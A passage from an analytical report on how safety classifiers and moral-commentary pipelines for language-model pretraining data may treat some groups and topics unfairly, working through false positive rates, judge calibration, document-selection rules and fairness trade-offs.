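| Harmful documents | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmful and flagged | 700 | 70 |
| Harmless and flagged | 900 | 297 |
| All flagged | 1,600 | 367 |
| Selection rate | 16.0% | 3.7% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 3% |
| Precision | 44% | 19% |

The classifier detects 70% of the harmful documents on both topics, but it wrongly flags harmless documents about racism more than three times as often as harmless documents on the other topic. If the false positive rate were 3% for both, it would flag 970 documents about racism, or 9.7%. About half the gap in selection rates therefore comes from real differences in harm, and the rest from extra false positives. Equalizing the selection rates would be a bad remedy, because a classifier that could flag only 367 documents about racism would miss at least 63% of the harmful ones even if every flag were correct.

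Precision is higher for racism because the topic contains more harmful text, so an auditor who checked only flagged documents might be misled into thinking the classifier works better on that topic.

Errors on a topic also affect the people who write about it most. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless documents about racism and 3% of harmless documents on other topics, regardless of author. If 30% of one community's harmless documents are about racism, compared with 5% of everyone else's, the community's false positive rate is 0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 3% = 5.1%, while everyone else's is about 3.4%. Comparing the groups within each topic would show that the gap comes from the topic. The community would still receive more unwarranted comments, but the fix would be better training examples about racism, not more examples of the community's style.

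The calculation also depends on how the judges define harm. If they follow the SafeLM grading rules, they may count flags on factual pages about sexual health or suicide prevention as correct. Those topics would then appear to contain a lot of harmful text and few false positives.

Dolma 3's 24 topic labels are probably too broad to separate sexual health from the rest of medicine. With so many categories, chance can also exaggerate the gap between the highest and lowest error rates. *Harm Is Behavioural* calculates that if 20 groups all have a true error rate of 10%, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by an average of 11.1 percentage points with samples of 100 cases per group, and by 5.6 points with samples of 400.

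### Errors found so far, by group and topic

None of these studies tested the SafeLM classifier. "Strength" in the table refers to the evidence for the filters the researchers did test.

| Group or topic | Kind of text | Direction found | Filter type | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | About | Flagged more often than men | Word lists, toxicity classifiers | Moderate for the gap; weak for error, since nobody judged the flags |
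| Men | About | Dropped more often than women | Quality classifiers | Moderate; two rebuilt filters |
| Transgender people, Central Americans | About | Flagged more often | Word list, guard models | Weak; sentences selected through earlier flags |
| Users of queer slang | Mostly by | Harmless text flagged, harmful text missed | Toxicity classifiers | Moderate; checked labels but no comparison group |
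| Users of queer slang | Mostly by | Possibly dropped | Quality filters | Weak; correlation across terms |
| Students in rural or poorer areas | By | Lower scores | GPT-3-style quality classifier | Moderate; large sample, small effects |
| Website owners in Asia | By | Dropped more often | English detectors | Strong; millions of sites, topic controlled |
| Christian websites | By and topic | Kept more often | English detector | Moderate; no evidence on toxicity classifiers |
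| Health advice, politics, sex work | Topic | Flagged where readers would keep the text | Toxicity classifiers, guard models | Weak; two readers, 500 sentences |
| Racism, drug use, sexual health | Topic | No measured false positive rates | Toxicity classifiers | None |
| Arabic and romanised Hindi | In the language | Implicit hate missed | Word list, guard models | Moderate; native-speaker tests, artificial sentences |
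| Grooming, coercion and scams in indirect language | Topic | Probably missed | All types | Weak; no paired test data |

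## Reading what the commentary says about wrongly flagged text

A wrongly flagged text will probably get a mild comment, because Minder and colleagues told their generator to assume that most texts are harmless and didn't give it the classifier's score. A harmless post that scored 4 should therefore get the same kind of one-sentence note, blaming no one, as a harmless post from the random sample.

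This argument works for many of the false positives in the published audit, such as source code and domain ownership records, which contain no moral content for the generator to comment on.

The short-note rule works less well for writing by and about people, because the instructions define "benign" narrowly. A text needs no citation only if it has no connection at all with the constitution's themes, which include violence, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and self-harm. An obituary for a murder victim and a joke between friends that contains a slur both have such a connection, so they don't qualify for the short note even though neither is objectionable. Toxicity classifiers react to many of the same themes, so the rule often doesn't cover the harmless texts they flag by mistake.

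### What the generator has to cite

The generator starts with a brief analysis that scans the text for the constitution's themes, assesses whether the text endorses harm or only depicts it, and lists the articles to cite. It then writes the comment in both the first and the third person, with the same citations in each. The main models trained only on the first-person version. The instructions also include a list of standard pairings, and the most relevant ones follow.

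| Content | Article to cite |
|---|---|
| Slurs, hate speech | 2.3, Hate Speech and Incitement |
| Violence, physical harm | 2.1, Physical Safety |
| Murder, torture, trafficking and similar crimes | 2.7, Serious Wrongdoing |
| Explicit sexual content, sexual violence, intimate images shared without consent | 2.8, Sexual Violence and Abuse |
| Self-harm, suicide | 5.3, Mental Health and Self-Harm |
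| Advocacy of illegal activity | 6.1, Rule of Law and Due Process |

The rules require a citation of article 2.3 for even a single slur in passing, and they also call for citations when a text harmlessly mentions the listed themes. Fiction, news, satire and teaching material are not exempt. A comment without citations must be short, so a slur that requires a citation also allows the generator to write a longer comment.

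The judge model that helped choose the generator enforced these rules. It scored each comment from 1 to 5 on four criteria and rejected any that scored 2 or below on any criterion. If a text touched a listed theme and the comment cited nothing, the comment could score at most 2 for its use of the constitution, however well written. An AI agent then revised the generator's instructions to reduce rejections. Comments were most often rejected because the generator had noted a concern in its analysis but not cited it, so the revisions pushed it to cite more. They also pushed it to write less about text that was harmless in the narrow sense.

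Under the judge's instructions, the purpose of a citation "is contextualization, not accusation." For example, a comment can cite the article on hate speech to point out that a text exposes hatred. Whether the compulsory citations do harm therefore depends on what the articles condemn and on what the generator writes around the article number.

### What the articles condemn

Several articles protect the texts most at risk of being wrongly flagged. Article 2.3 condemns slurs "used to attack" and accepts educational framing and critical documentation of hate. Under article 2.7, journalism and documentary work that exposes atrocities affirms the constitution's values. A note to that article excludes conduct whose legal status varies between countries, such as drug use and sex work, and places it under autonomy or governance instead.

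Minder and colleagues added more protection in the writing guidelines, which tell the generator to avoid a moralising tone, to distinguish portraying wrongdoing from glorifying it, and to map disagreement on contested issues without taking a side. For hate speech, the guidelines include the question "Would a reasonable member of the targeted group experience this as an attack?" This might help, since Sap and colleagues found that crowd workers judged tweets in African American English less harshly when they had to consider the author's likely race. But a generator that misunderstands a community's speech may also misjudge how its members would take a remark.

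Article 4.2, on tone and register, is one of two articles that offer less protection. It treats "gratuitously aggressive, vulgar, or inflammatory language" as a violation, but it also requires sensitivity to context and audience, so swearing among friends should be acceptable. However, the generator decides whether swearing is gratuitous, and Dorn and colleagues found that language models detect anger in African American English where its speakers don't. A generator with the same weakness would find more violations of article 4.2 in that dialect. The standard pairings don't mention vulgarity, so citing the article is mostly optional. The citation rate is therefore useful to an auditor, because it reflects the generator's judgement more than the rules.

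The generator must cite article 2.8 for explicit sexual content, but the article covers only abuse, coercion, harassment and the sexualisation of minors, not consensual sex between adults. The note on sex work places an escort's explicit advertisement under autonomy or governance, yet the generator must still cite the article on sexual violence for it. This conflicts with the judge's list of required citations, which pairs article 2.8 only with sexual violence and abuse.

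### Three passages worked through

Three invented passages show how much depends on the rules. In the first, a gay man wishes a friend a happy birthday online, calls him by an anti-gay slur that both men use about themselves, and teases him about his driving. The second is a clinic's web page for gay men that explains how to prevent HIV during anal sex and how often to get tested. In the third, a local historian describes how a mob took a Black man from jail and hanged him. The historian quotes a newspaper of the time that used a slur and praised the mob, then condemns both the newspaper and the mob.

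| Passage | What the rules settle | What the generator must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Birthday post | Article 2.3 is compulsory | Whether the slur is friendly; whether the tone violates article 4.2 |
| Sexual-health page | Some citation is compulsory for sexual content, and article 2.8 if the content is "explicit" | Whether plain medical language is explicit; whether to credit the page with supporting health |
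| Account of a lynching | Articles 2.1, 2.3 and 2.7 are compulsory; documentary framing is legitimate | Whether the account is critical; whom to criticise |

The birthday post doesn't violate article 2.3, because the slur is not an attack. A good comment would cite the article and add that the word is affectionate here. But neither the constitution nor the prompts mention reclaimed slurs, and the generator has to infer from the text before the insertion point that both men are gay. The same word would be an attack if it came from a hostile stranger. If the post gives no clue about the friendship, even a careful human reader might not be able to tell whether the word is affectionate or hostile.

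The judge's rules make a missing citation easier to catch than a mistaken accusation. A citation is missing if the text contains a slur and the comment contains no article number, whereas detecting a mistaken accusation requires interpreting the banter correctly. The judge's instructions penalise comments that mischaracterise a text, for example by treating comedy as endorsement or news reporting as advocacy, and a low enough score leads to rejection. Friendly use of a slur isn't among the examples. The instructions also penalise comments that understate the severity of harmful content, but not comments that overstate it. When the agent tuned the generator against this judge, it was therefore more likely to correct omissions than unfair criticism.

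The best citation for the health page would be article 5.1, which counts content that supports health as affirming individual wellbeing. If the generator treats the page as explicit, it must also cite article 2.8. The model would then train on advice about sex between men followed by the number of an article on sexual violence. The comment might explain that the page has nothing to do with violence, or it might give the number without explanation.

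An auditor could test whether the page's audience matters by comparing the page with an equally explicit one for straight couples. If both get article 2.8, the pairing rule is too broad. If only the page for gay men gets it, the generator is treating the two groups differently.

The instruction to map disagreement could make this comment worse. A generator that treats homosexuality as a contested matter might add moral objections to a page of medical advice. Article 1.3 is a reason not to add them, because it requires equal treatment regardless of sexual orientation, but the choice between the two instructions is left to the generator.

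The rules determine most of the comment on the lynching. The comment should cite at least three articles and present the account as legitimate history. Even a perfect generator following these rules would produce a high citation rate on pages about Black history, so that rate is not by itself evidence of bias.

Timing is a greater risk, because the comment may come before the historian's response. Suppose the newspaper quotation comes 30% of the way through the page and the response at 60%. The density of insertion points rises steadily from about zero over the first fifth of a document and is constant after that, so the chance that one lands between the quotation and the response is

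(0.6 − 0.3) / 0.9 ≈ 33%.

The 0.9 is the 0.8 of the document that has full density plus half of the first 0.2. So in a third of cases, the generator would receive the praise for the mob without the condemnation. Minder and colleagues also limited annotated documents to 1,920 tokens, so a response near the end of a long article wouldn't appear. The danger is smaller if the historian's attitude is clear from the opening, as it usually would be, and greater if the document begins with a long quotation.

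### Who checked the comments

All six reviewers of the trial comments were co-authors of the paper. They reviewed only 83 comments, on documents drawn from all six safety scores. If one in a thousand of those documents were in African American English, there would be only about an 8% chance that the 83 included any. At one in a hundred, the chance would be 57%, and the sample would still include fewer than one such document on average. The reviews were enough to catch general faults, such as comments that summarise the text instead of reflecting on it, but far too few to compare groups.

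The judge needed about 50 revisions to reach its 80% agreement with these reviewers. Simple agreement can be misleading, because two people who accept nearly everything will agree nearly always, whatever they think of the details. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two parties would agree if each kept its overall acceptance rate but decided independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge's kappa rose from 0.37 to about 0.55, which is often called moderate agreement.

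An agreement of 80% and a kappa of 0.55 imply a chance agreement of about 56%, which is what we would expect if the reviewers and the judge each accepted about two thirds of the comments. The reviewers would then reject about 33 of every 100 comments. If the 20 disagreements split evenly, the judge would accept 10 of those 33, or about 30%. The judge would therefore be a fairly lenient substitute for the reviewers, even on the faults they noticed.

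The figure is also imprecise. Minder and colleagues found that kappa for the same judge prompt could vary by about 0.13 from run to run, and they describe the calibration numbers as illustrative because the reviews and guidelines were still changing. They don't report how often the reviewers agreed with each other, so it is hard to tell whether 0.55 reflects a weak judge or a task on which people disagree too.

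The judge accepted 96% to 98% of the chosen generator's comments on benign documents, but only about 91% of its comments on documents with the highest safety scores. Rejections were thus at least twice as common on high-scoring documents, although the classifier had graded most of those documents too severely. The other candidate generators did worse, with acceptance as low as 77% on documents that scored 4.

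The judge screened only trial comments. The paper describes no similar check on the 51.4 million comments in the training data, where the pipeline retried failed generations but didn't assess quality. If the judge's overall rejection rate of 4.6% held there, it would have rejected about 2.4 million of them. The number that blame someone unfairly is unknown, because the judge also rejects comments for missing a citation.

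### Rewriting flagged pages instead of commenting on them

Maini and colleagues instead had Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, rewrite flagged pages that scored 1 to 3 as lessons for middle-school students. Each lesson had a randomly chosen format, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter, a children's video or a conversation between a parent and a child. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.

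The published example starts from a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to the caption, two of the Black victims are still hanging and the third is on the ground, and such postcards were popular souvenirs in the United States. In the rewrite, a child asks about a postcard of people hanging from trees. The parent answers that lynchings were a very painful part of the country's history, often connected to racism and a lack of respect for "people who are different from us".

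The parent clearly condemns the killings, and the rewrite explains the racism that the caption leaves unstated. But the printed opening of the conversation omits the place, the year, the number of victims and the trade in souvenirs. It doesn't state that the victims were Black, and it adds trees that the caption doesn't mention. The phrase "different from us" also implies that the family doesn't belong to the group that was attacked. One example can't establish how often rewriting has these effects, but Maini and colleagues chose this one to demonstrate that the method works.

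Rewriting a document risks losing information. Early prompts produced overly sanitised versions that skipped critical details, and the prompts were then revised to retain as many ideas as possible. A comment avoids this problem because the original stays in the training data. If the generator misreads a historian's account of a lynching, the model still learns what happened and who did it.

Rewriting also affects more documents because it starts at a score of 1, which a post can receive for slang alone under the grading rules. A harmless post in African American English could therefore be rewritten as a lesson for schoolchildren, and none of the rewriting prompts includes an instruction to preserve the author's dialect. Minder and colleagues' pipeline would leave the text of the same post unchanged, with about a one-in-seventeen chance of adding a comment.

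False positives with a score of 4 or 5 get the worst results. A generator that writes commentary can say that nothing is wrong with a text, but the prompt for refusals instructs the model to write a request containing "problematic elements from the original text" and gives no alternative for a text without any. The model therefore has to invent a wrong and attribute it to someone. If the birthday post scored 4 because of its slur, the model would have to turn a friendly greeting into something like a request for help with harassment. The health page could become a request for sexual content, followed by a polite refusal. Another step then converts these dialogues into articles of moral education.

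Maini and colleagues replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names and occupations to add variety. Anyone auditing such data should check whether names associated with particular groups are given more often to the person making the harmful request.

### A coding scheme for comparing comments

Nobody has published a comparison of reflections across groups, but making one would take little computing time. The generator's weights, its instructions and the constitution are all public, so an auditor can generate new comments on chosen texts instead of searching the corpus for rare ones. The full production run generated nearly 4,000 comments per GPU-hour. At that rate, 300 matched pairs of texts with five insertion points each would take less than an hour on one GPU. Most of the effort would go into finding harmless texts, having members of the relevant communities confirm that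 they are harmless, and reading the comments.

The auditor could record five things about each comment.

| Measure | How to record it | How to interpret a gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Citation rate | Whether the comment cites any article | May follow from the rules if one group's texts contain more listed themes |
| Articles cited | Each article number, with compulsory and optional citations counted separately | Extra optional citations, such as 4.2 for tone, point to the generator's own judgement |
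| Length | Number of tokens | Compare comments with the same number of citations, since citations permit longer comments |
| Stance | Blame, context, approval or no concern | Blame in comments on harmless text is the main error to look for |
| Target of blame | The author, the people described, or a third party | Blaming a lynch mob is correct; blaming the historian is an error |

"Blame" means that a comment attributes a wrong to someone, and "context" means that it names a sensitive theme without doing so, for example by noting that a slur is affectionate or that a passage documents racism. Many comments will be hard to classify. For example, a comment that cites article 2.3 and says the word "carries a painful history" criticises nobody outright but still treats the speaker's language as a problem. Coders need a rule for such cases before they start. A reasonable rule is to count them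 separately as implied blame and report the results with and without them.

About 10% of the comments in the original training data also contain a fact about the persona, such as its name or the laboratory that made it. Minder and colleagues inserted these facts for an experiment they later abandoned. The facts lengthen a comment regardless of the text it is about, so anyone coding the published data should remove them before measuring comment length.

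Two people should code each comment independently, and their agreement should be measured with kappa because blame will probably be rare. If each coder finds blame in 50 of 1,000 comments but they agree on only 25 of those, their simple agreement is 95%, while kappa is about 0.47. At least one coder should know the community well, for the same reason that speakers of a dialect should judge whether texts in it are harmful. It also helps if the coders first judge stance from the comment alone, with group names masked, and then check it against the text. Otherwise their expectations about a group could influence what they count as blame.

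An auditor needs more texts to detect a smaller gap in blame rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 15%, the auditor needs about 140 texts per group. For a difference between 5% and 10%, the number rises to about 435 per group. Several comments on the same text don't count as separate texts, but they show how much the stance depends on where the comment is inserted.

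If there is a gap, the auditor can change one instruction at a time and generate the comments again. The sentence about single slurs could require article 2.3 only when the slur is an attack, and the pairing for article 2.8 could cover only abuse. If the blame disappears, the instructions caused it, and they are easy to correct before a training run. If it remains, the generator probably misreads the texts. Adding a line about who is speaking to whom would then test whether the generator lacks that information or fails to use it.

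The results should be reported separately for flagged texts and for texts from the random sample, because biases in the classifier and the generator multiply. In the earlier hypothetical, the classifier wrongly flags 3% of group A's harmless texts and 9% of group B's, and an unflagged document has a 5% chance of getting a comment. Suppose the generator unfairly blames someone in 5% of its comments on group A's wrongly flagged texts and in 1% of its comments on group A's randomly chosen harmless texts. Suppose it is also biased against group B, so that both rates are three times as high for that group, at 15% and 3%.

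| | Unfair comments per 10,000 harmless documents |
|---|---|
| Group A | 20 |
| Group B, if only the classifier is biased | 50 |
| Group B, if only the generator is biased | 60 |
| Group B, if both are biased | 149 |

An auditor who examined only the classifier would expect 50 unfair comments about group B, a third of the actual total. An auditor who read equal numbers of comments from each group would find the threefold difference in blame but miss that group B's harmless texts also receive more comments.

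## Choosing which documents to annotate

The same classifier errors can produce very different sets of comments, depending on the rule for selecting documents from their scores. The table applies several rules to the hypothetical groups A and B from earlier. In both groups, 2% of documents are harmful and the classifier detects 70% of them, but it wrongly flags 3% of A's harmless documents and 9% of B's.

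| Rule | Harmless documents annotated per 10,000 (A / B) | Harmful documents annotated (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold plus benign sample | 785 / 1,355 | 72% / 72% |
| Random 10% | 1,000 / 1,000 | 10% / 10% |
| Everything | 10,000 / 10,000 | 100% / 100% |
| Re-check by a fair model | 529 / 586 | 68% / 68% |
| Re-check by a model that shares the bias | 529 / 1,070 | 68% / 68% |
| Larger benign sample for B | 785 / 2,038 | 72% / 74% |
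| Higher threshold for B | 785 / 785 | 72% / 52% |

Minder and colleagues chose documents using a classifier threshold and added a sample of benign documents. Nobody seems to have published a trial of re-checking, balancing or group-specific thresholds for moral commentary, so the figures for those rules are based on assumptions given below.

### Threshold plus a benign sample

This rule concentrates the comments on harmful text. In the example, it selects most of the harmful documents but only about a tenth of the corpus. Scoring the source pool and writing the comments took about 13,600 GPU-hours in total.

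It also leaves a large skew, with B's harmless documents getting comments 1.7 times as often as A's. Mistaken flags by the classifier account for 66% of B's annotated harmless documents, compared with 38% of A's.

The random half of the selection seems worth keeping. Minder and colleagues tested this on models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens with reflections from a pilot batch of about 5 million harmful and 5 million benign documents. Models trained with reflections on only the harmful documents or only the benign ones were worse at resisting attempts to obtain harmful answers than the model trained with both. They also did worse on ConstitutionEval, which has 678 scenarios, each with four possible actions, only one of which complies with the constitution.

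This is weaker support for the mixture than it appears. Minder and colleagues don't mention adding reflections to replace the omitted half, so each one-sided version probably had about half as many. Some of the loss could come from having fewer reflections rather than from one-sidedness. There was also little room for differences on ConstitutionEval, where the mixed version scored 37%, a model without reflections scored 26%, and guessing would score 25%. The team's confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs. The published result gives no reason to think that equal halves are best. A better test would keep the number of reflections fixed and vary the harmful share, for example from 10% to 90%.

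### Random selection

Choosing documents at random removes the selecting classifier and its bias, so every group's documents have the same chance of getting a comment. Any remaining skew comes from the generator or from the filters that shaped the corpus. Random selection also saves the 579 GPU-hours of scoring, about 4% of the total.

Annotating a random tenth of the corpus would leave 90% of harmful documents without a comment, and because harmful text is rare, only about one in twenty of the selected documents would be flagged. The selection would closely resemble the benign-only version that did worse in the ablation. Random selection may still suit a developer who mainly wants the persona to comment on ordinary life, but it looks inefficient for teaching the persona to object to harm.

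### Annotating everything

At the published rate of 13,012 GPU-hours for 51.4 million reflections, annotating all 500 million documents would take about 127,000 GPU-hours, roughly 20 times what it took to train the 3-billion-parameter model. Minder and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, could annotate 102 million documents in 10,800 GPU-hours, which implies about 53,000 for the whole corpus. Their automated judge accepted 90.6% of gpt-oss-120b's trial reflections, compared with 95.4% for the generator they chose.

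Annotation also takes less compute relative to training as the trained model gets larger, because the compute needed to generate a comment doesn't depend on the size of the model trained on it. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same text would take roughly 147,000 GPU-hours at the same efficiency. Annotating everything with the original generator would then take a little less compute than the training run, and annotating a tenth would take about 9% as much. The compute saved by selecting documents therefore matters most for small research models.

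Annotating every document removes the selection skew but gives the generator more opportunities to make mistakes. In the earlier example of a generator biased against B, the threshold rule led to 20 unfair comments per 10,000 harmless documents from A and 149 from B. With every document annotated, the same generator would produce 112 unfair comments for A and 408 for B. But the unfair share of all comments on harmless text would fall from 2.5% to 1.1% for A and from 11% to 4.1% for B.

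The share of comments on a group's writing that find fault probably matters more than the number. The model isn't trained to produce the token that introduces a reflection, so it learns what these comments contain but doesn't directly learn how often to make them. If most comments on harmless posts in a dialect say that nothing is wrong, the model should come to expect that response. This is an inference from the training objective, and nobody has tested it by varying the share and the number separately.

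### Safety Reflection Pretraining as a test case

Li and colleagues made it practical to annotate every document by replacing written comments with short verdicts. In their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, a safety model with only 0.6 billion parameters judges each segment of up to about 100 words. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web text annotated this way, then used the same kind of verdicts in post-training. In one stress test, this model gave unsafe answers 7.5% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a model with verdicts only in post-training and 64.2% for a model without verdicts. Its general abilities were about the same as those of the model without verdicts.

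Every verdict still depends on a classifier. If it made the same errors on the two groups as in the example, it would label 9% of B's harmless texts unsafe, against 3% of A's. The advantage over selective annotation is that the other 91% of B's harmless texts would carry a "Safe" verdict, so the model would train on many more correct judgements of B's writing than wrong ones.

Judging short segments creates more chances for error. Suppose a document has eight segments and the classifier wrongly flags each with a probability of 1%. The chance of at least one wrong verdict is

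1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 8%,

and at 3% per segment it rises to 22%. In practice the errors would cluster in certain documents, so fewer documents would have any, but those would have more. Wider spacing would mean fewer decisions, but when Li and colleagues tried segments of 200, 300 and 1,000 words with a smaller model, it was less robust than with 100. A wrong verdict also has a particular effect here, because an end-of-text token follows every unsafe verdict and teaches the model to stop. If the errors were concentrated in one dialect, the model could learn to break off when writing in it.

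Li and colleagues compared their verdict model with the SafeLM classifier on chatbot requests and answers. The verdict model correctly passed 96.4% of safe answers and caught 91.3% of unsafe ones, compared with 87.5% and 70.2% for the SafeLM classifier. On users' requests, however, the verdict model wrongly flagged 37% of the safe ones, and the SafeLM classifier wrongly flagged 41%. Li and colleagues don't break down either set of results by dialect or community, and both could differ on web pages. A developer who prefers threshold selection could still try the newer verdict model, since better scores improve any rule that depends on them.

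The same paper suggests annotating only a later portion of the training text to save money. Annotating every document in the last tenth, without selecting by harm score, would cost about as much as annotating the current selection from the whole corpus. But Li and colleagues haven't tested this, and Minder and colleagues found that reflections introduced only at the end of pretraining helped the model resist harmful requests but did less to make it follow the constitution.

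### Re-checking flagged text with a stronger model

A classifier that needs little compute can read the whole corpus and pass only the flagged documents to a more capable model, which confirms or removes each flag. The second check is attractive because the audit of the SafeLM classifier implies that 62% to 90% of its flags are mistaken, so even a moderately good second model could remove millions of wrong flags.

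The compute needed to re-check flagged documents depends on which model reads them. If about half of the 51.4 million documents are flagged, re-checking them with a model that uses as much compute as the generator would take up to 6,500 GPU-hours. Removing nine tenths of the wrong flags would save 3,600 to 5,300 GPU-hours of writing comments, so the total would be about 15,000 to 16,500. A verdict is shorter than a comment, so it should take less compute. Minder and colleagues estimated that Kimi K2.5 would need 1.7 million GPU-hours to annotate 102 million documents. At that rate, the same re-check could take about 430,000 GPU-hours, so Kimi K2.5 is practical for auditing a sample but not for reading every flagged document.

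In the two-group example, suppose the stronger model confirms 95% of correct flags and clears 90% of wrong ones in both groups. Cleared documents return to the pool for the random draw, which stays at 5%.

| | Before re-check | Fair re-check | Re-check with shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, group A | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| False positive rate, group B | 9.0% | 0.9% | 6.0% |
| Gap in percentage points | 6.0 | 0.6 | 5.7 |
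| Ratio of B's rate to A's | 3 | 3 | 20 |

A fair re-check removes 90% of the errors from each group, so the gap shrinks by 90% but the ratio stays at three to one. Once the benign sample is included, B's harmless documents get comments only 1.1 times as often as A's.

The last column assumes that the stronger model clears 90% of A's wrong flags but only a third of B's, perhaps because it also labels a dialect as angry when its speakers wouldn't. The gap between the two groups hardly changes, but the ratio gets much worse, and B's harmless documents now get comments twice as often as A's. Total errors would still fall, so a developer who looked only at that number would conclude that the second model had fixed the problem.

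Before using a re-check, the developer should therefore measure how often the stronger model clears harmless flagged texts from each group, with people who know the group's speech judging which texts are harmless. A re-check of flagged documents also can't recover harmful ones that the classifier missed. To find more of those, the stronger model would have to check some unflagged documents too.

### Balancing the sample

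Keeping the same number of flagged documents from each group would work as badly here as for the topics of racism and home repair. If the developer kept only as many of B's flagged documents as of A's, the share of B's harmful documents selected through flags would fall from 70% to about 30%, and about 86% of the flagged documents kept would still be harmless.

Adding harmless text is a better option. The developer could keep all the flagged documents but raise B's benign sample from 5% to 12.5% of its unflagged documents, so that flagged documents make up about 48% of the annotated text in both groups. If, for both groups, the generator unfairly blames someone in 5% of its comments on wrongly flagged texts and 1% of its comments on other harmless texts, the share of comments on B's harmless text that are unfair would fall from 3.7% to 2.8%, close to A's 2.5%. Dixon and colleagues similarly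 added harmless passages about over-represented groups to a classifier's training data.

The drawback is that B's harmless documents would receive even more comments than before, about 2.6 times as many as A's. The extra comments help if a model learns from frequent, mild commentary that the group's writing is unobjectionable, but they make matters worse if it learns that the writing needs moral assessment, even a favourable one.

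Balancing by topic is already feasible. *Dolma3* includes confidence scores for its topic labels, so a developer could enlarge the benign sample for topics with many false positives and leave out documents with uncertain labels. Balancing by dialect is much harder because the usual dialect model is very unreliable on web pages. Enlarging the benign sample using its labels would add many pages of search terms and imitations of the dialect to the annotated text, but would barely change how the persona treats actual speakers.

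### Setting a different threshold for each group

Raising the threshold for B until its false positive rate matches A's 3% would equalise the share of harmless text that gets comments, but it would also leave more of B's harmful text without them. How much more depends on how much the scores of harmful and harmless documents overlap. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier that detects 70% of B's harmful documents at a false positive rate of 9% detects only about 49% at 3%.

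This classifier separates harmful from harmless text less well for B. Moving the threshold changes the balance between the two errors but can't improve that separation. The SafeLM grades also have only six levels, so a developer would need the probabilities behind them to make fine adjustments. The developer would also have to know each document's group before choosing its threshold.

Retraining the classifier with harmless examples from the affected group could reduce both kinds of error, and only those examples would need group labels. Kim and colleagues got good results this way with a small number of dialect prompts, although on an easier task. Retraining seems the best option to try before group-specific thresholds. Where the group can be identified reliably, a larger benign sample could serve as a temporary measure.

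### Why the fairness measures conflict

The two groups in the example have the same share of harmful documents, so a better classifier could equalise both their false positive rates and their precision. When the harmful shares differ, as they do between topics, this is generally impossible. With h, d and f again standing for a group's harmful share, detection rate and false positive rate, its precision is

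P = h·d / [h·d + (1 − h)·f].

Solving for the false positive rate gives

f = [h / (1 − h)] × [(1 − P) / P] × d.

If two groups have the same P and d but different h, their f must also differ, unless the classifier makes no false positives or detects nothing. A developer could equalise P and f by letting d differ, but the classifier would then miss a larger share of the harm in one group than in the other.

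The conflict can be surprisingly large. In the earlier example, 10% of the documents about racism and 1% of those about home repair were harmful. If the false positive rate were 3% for both topics, precision would be 72% for racism and 19% for home repair. To lower precision for racism to 19% while still detecting the same share of harmful documents, the classifier would have to wrongly flag 33% of the harmless documents about racism.

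This result became well known through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants in the United States will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had reported that its error rates differed by race. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that applying an instrument free of predictive bias to groups with different reoffending rates leads directly to such differences. The longer 2017 version found that COMPAS had roughly equal precision across groups at cutoffs of 4 and above but unequal false positive and false negative rates. Chouldechova also pointed out that an instrument free of predictive bias can still have an unfair effect, depending on how people use it. The concern with COMPAS was stricter penalties for people rated high-risk, and the corresponding concern with training data is what the comments on flagged documents say.

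Using the full range of scores doesn't avoid the problem. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) considers scores that are calibrated, meaning that 30% of the documents with a score of 0.3 are harmful in every group. If x is the average score of a group's harmless documents and y that of its harmful ones, calibration requires

(1 − h)·x + h·y = h.

For two groups with different values of h, the same x and y can satisfy both equations only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction.

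Equal false positive and detection rates across topics are the better target for choosing documents. They mean that a document's topic doesn't affect its chance of being flagged, whether it is harmless or harmful. A developer who also publishes precision should include the share of documents on each topic that are harmful, so that readers don't mistake differences in precision for bias. Both rates still depend on who decided which documents were harmful.

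### Who should decide

The trade-off between unwarranted comments and missed abuse is only partly technical. In the example, B's members might accept false positives on 9% of their harmless documents if the persona then objects to 70% of the harmful ones, or they might prefer 3% and 49%. The developer can calculate the options but has no special knowledge of which mistake hurts more, and the answer may differ between text the group writes and abuse aimed at it.

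Community raters can't read tens of millions of documents, but they could judge the few hundred test documents, write rules for hard cases such as reclaimed slurs, and choose among a few thresholds after seeing examples of the errors each one makes. They will disagree, and a majority vote would hide that. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) offers a partial alternative: classifiers that predict how each annotator would label the moral content of a tweet. They predicted these labels better than a standard fine-tuned language model did. A developer could use such predictions to send disputed documents to human reviewers instead of forcing a single grade. But the experiments tested the classifiers on new tweets from the same annotators, so they don't establish that the method can predict the judgements of community members who never rated anything.

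Outsiders also need enough information to challenge the choice. Useful selection statistics would give, for each topic and major website, the number of distinct documents and copies, the share flagged, the share annotated, and estimates of both kinds of error with their margins. Minder and colleagues have released their data, so outsiders could calculate much of this, but the error estimates would need new human judgements. This is somewhat urgent because Minder and colleagues plan to use the method at production scale in future versions of Apertus, a family of open language models from Switzerland.

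Statistics by dialect, religion or sexuality are harder to produce responsibly. To balance a corpus on these traits, someone has to label documents with them, usually by inferring them from the words. These labels can be wrong, and even when they are correct they can reveal something the writer never disclosed. A public file that marked which web pages gay people or members of a religious minority had probably written would help anyone who wanted to harass them.

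Measuring bias requires far fewer labels than balancing the whole corpus. An auditor can use texts from writers who have agreed to take part, or from websites that openly serve a community, and publish only the totals. The developer can then use those texts to correct the classifier and use the same threshold for all writers, without keeping a record of each writer's presumed identity.

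## Testing whether a skew reached the model's values

Unwarranted comments on a group's writing matter only if they change how the trained model behaves, and nobody has published a test of whether they do. There is evidence that text added during pretraining can change a model's values, and that models are prejudiced against some dialects even without added commentary.

### Evidence that commentary changes values

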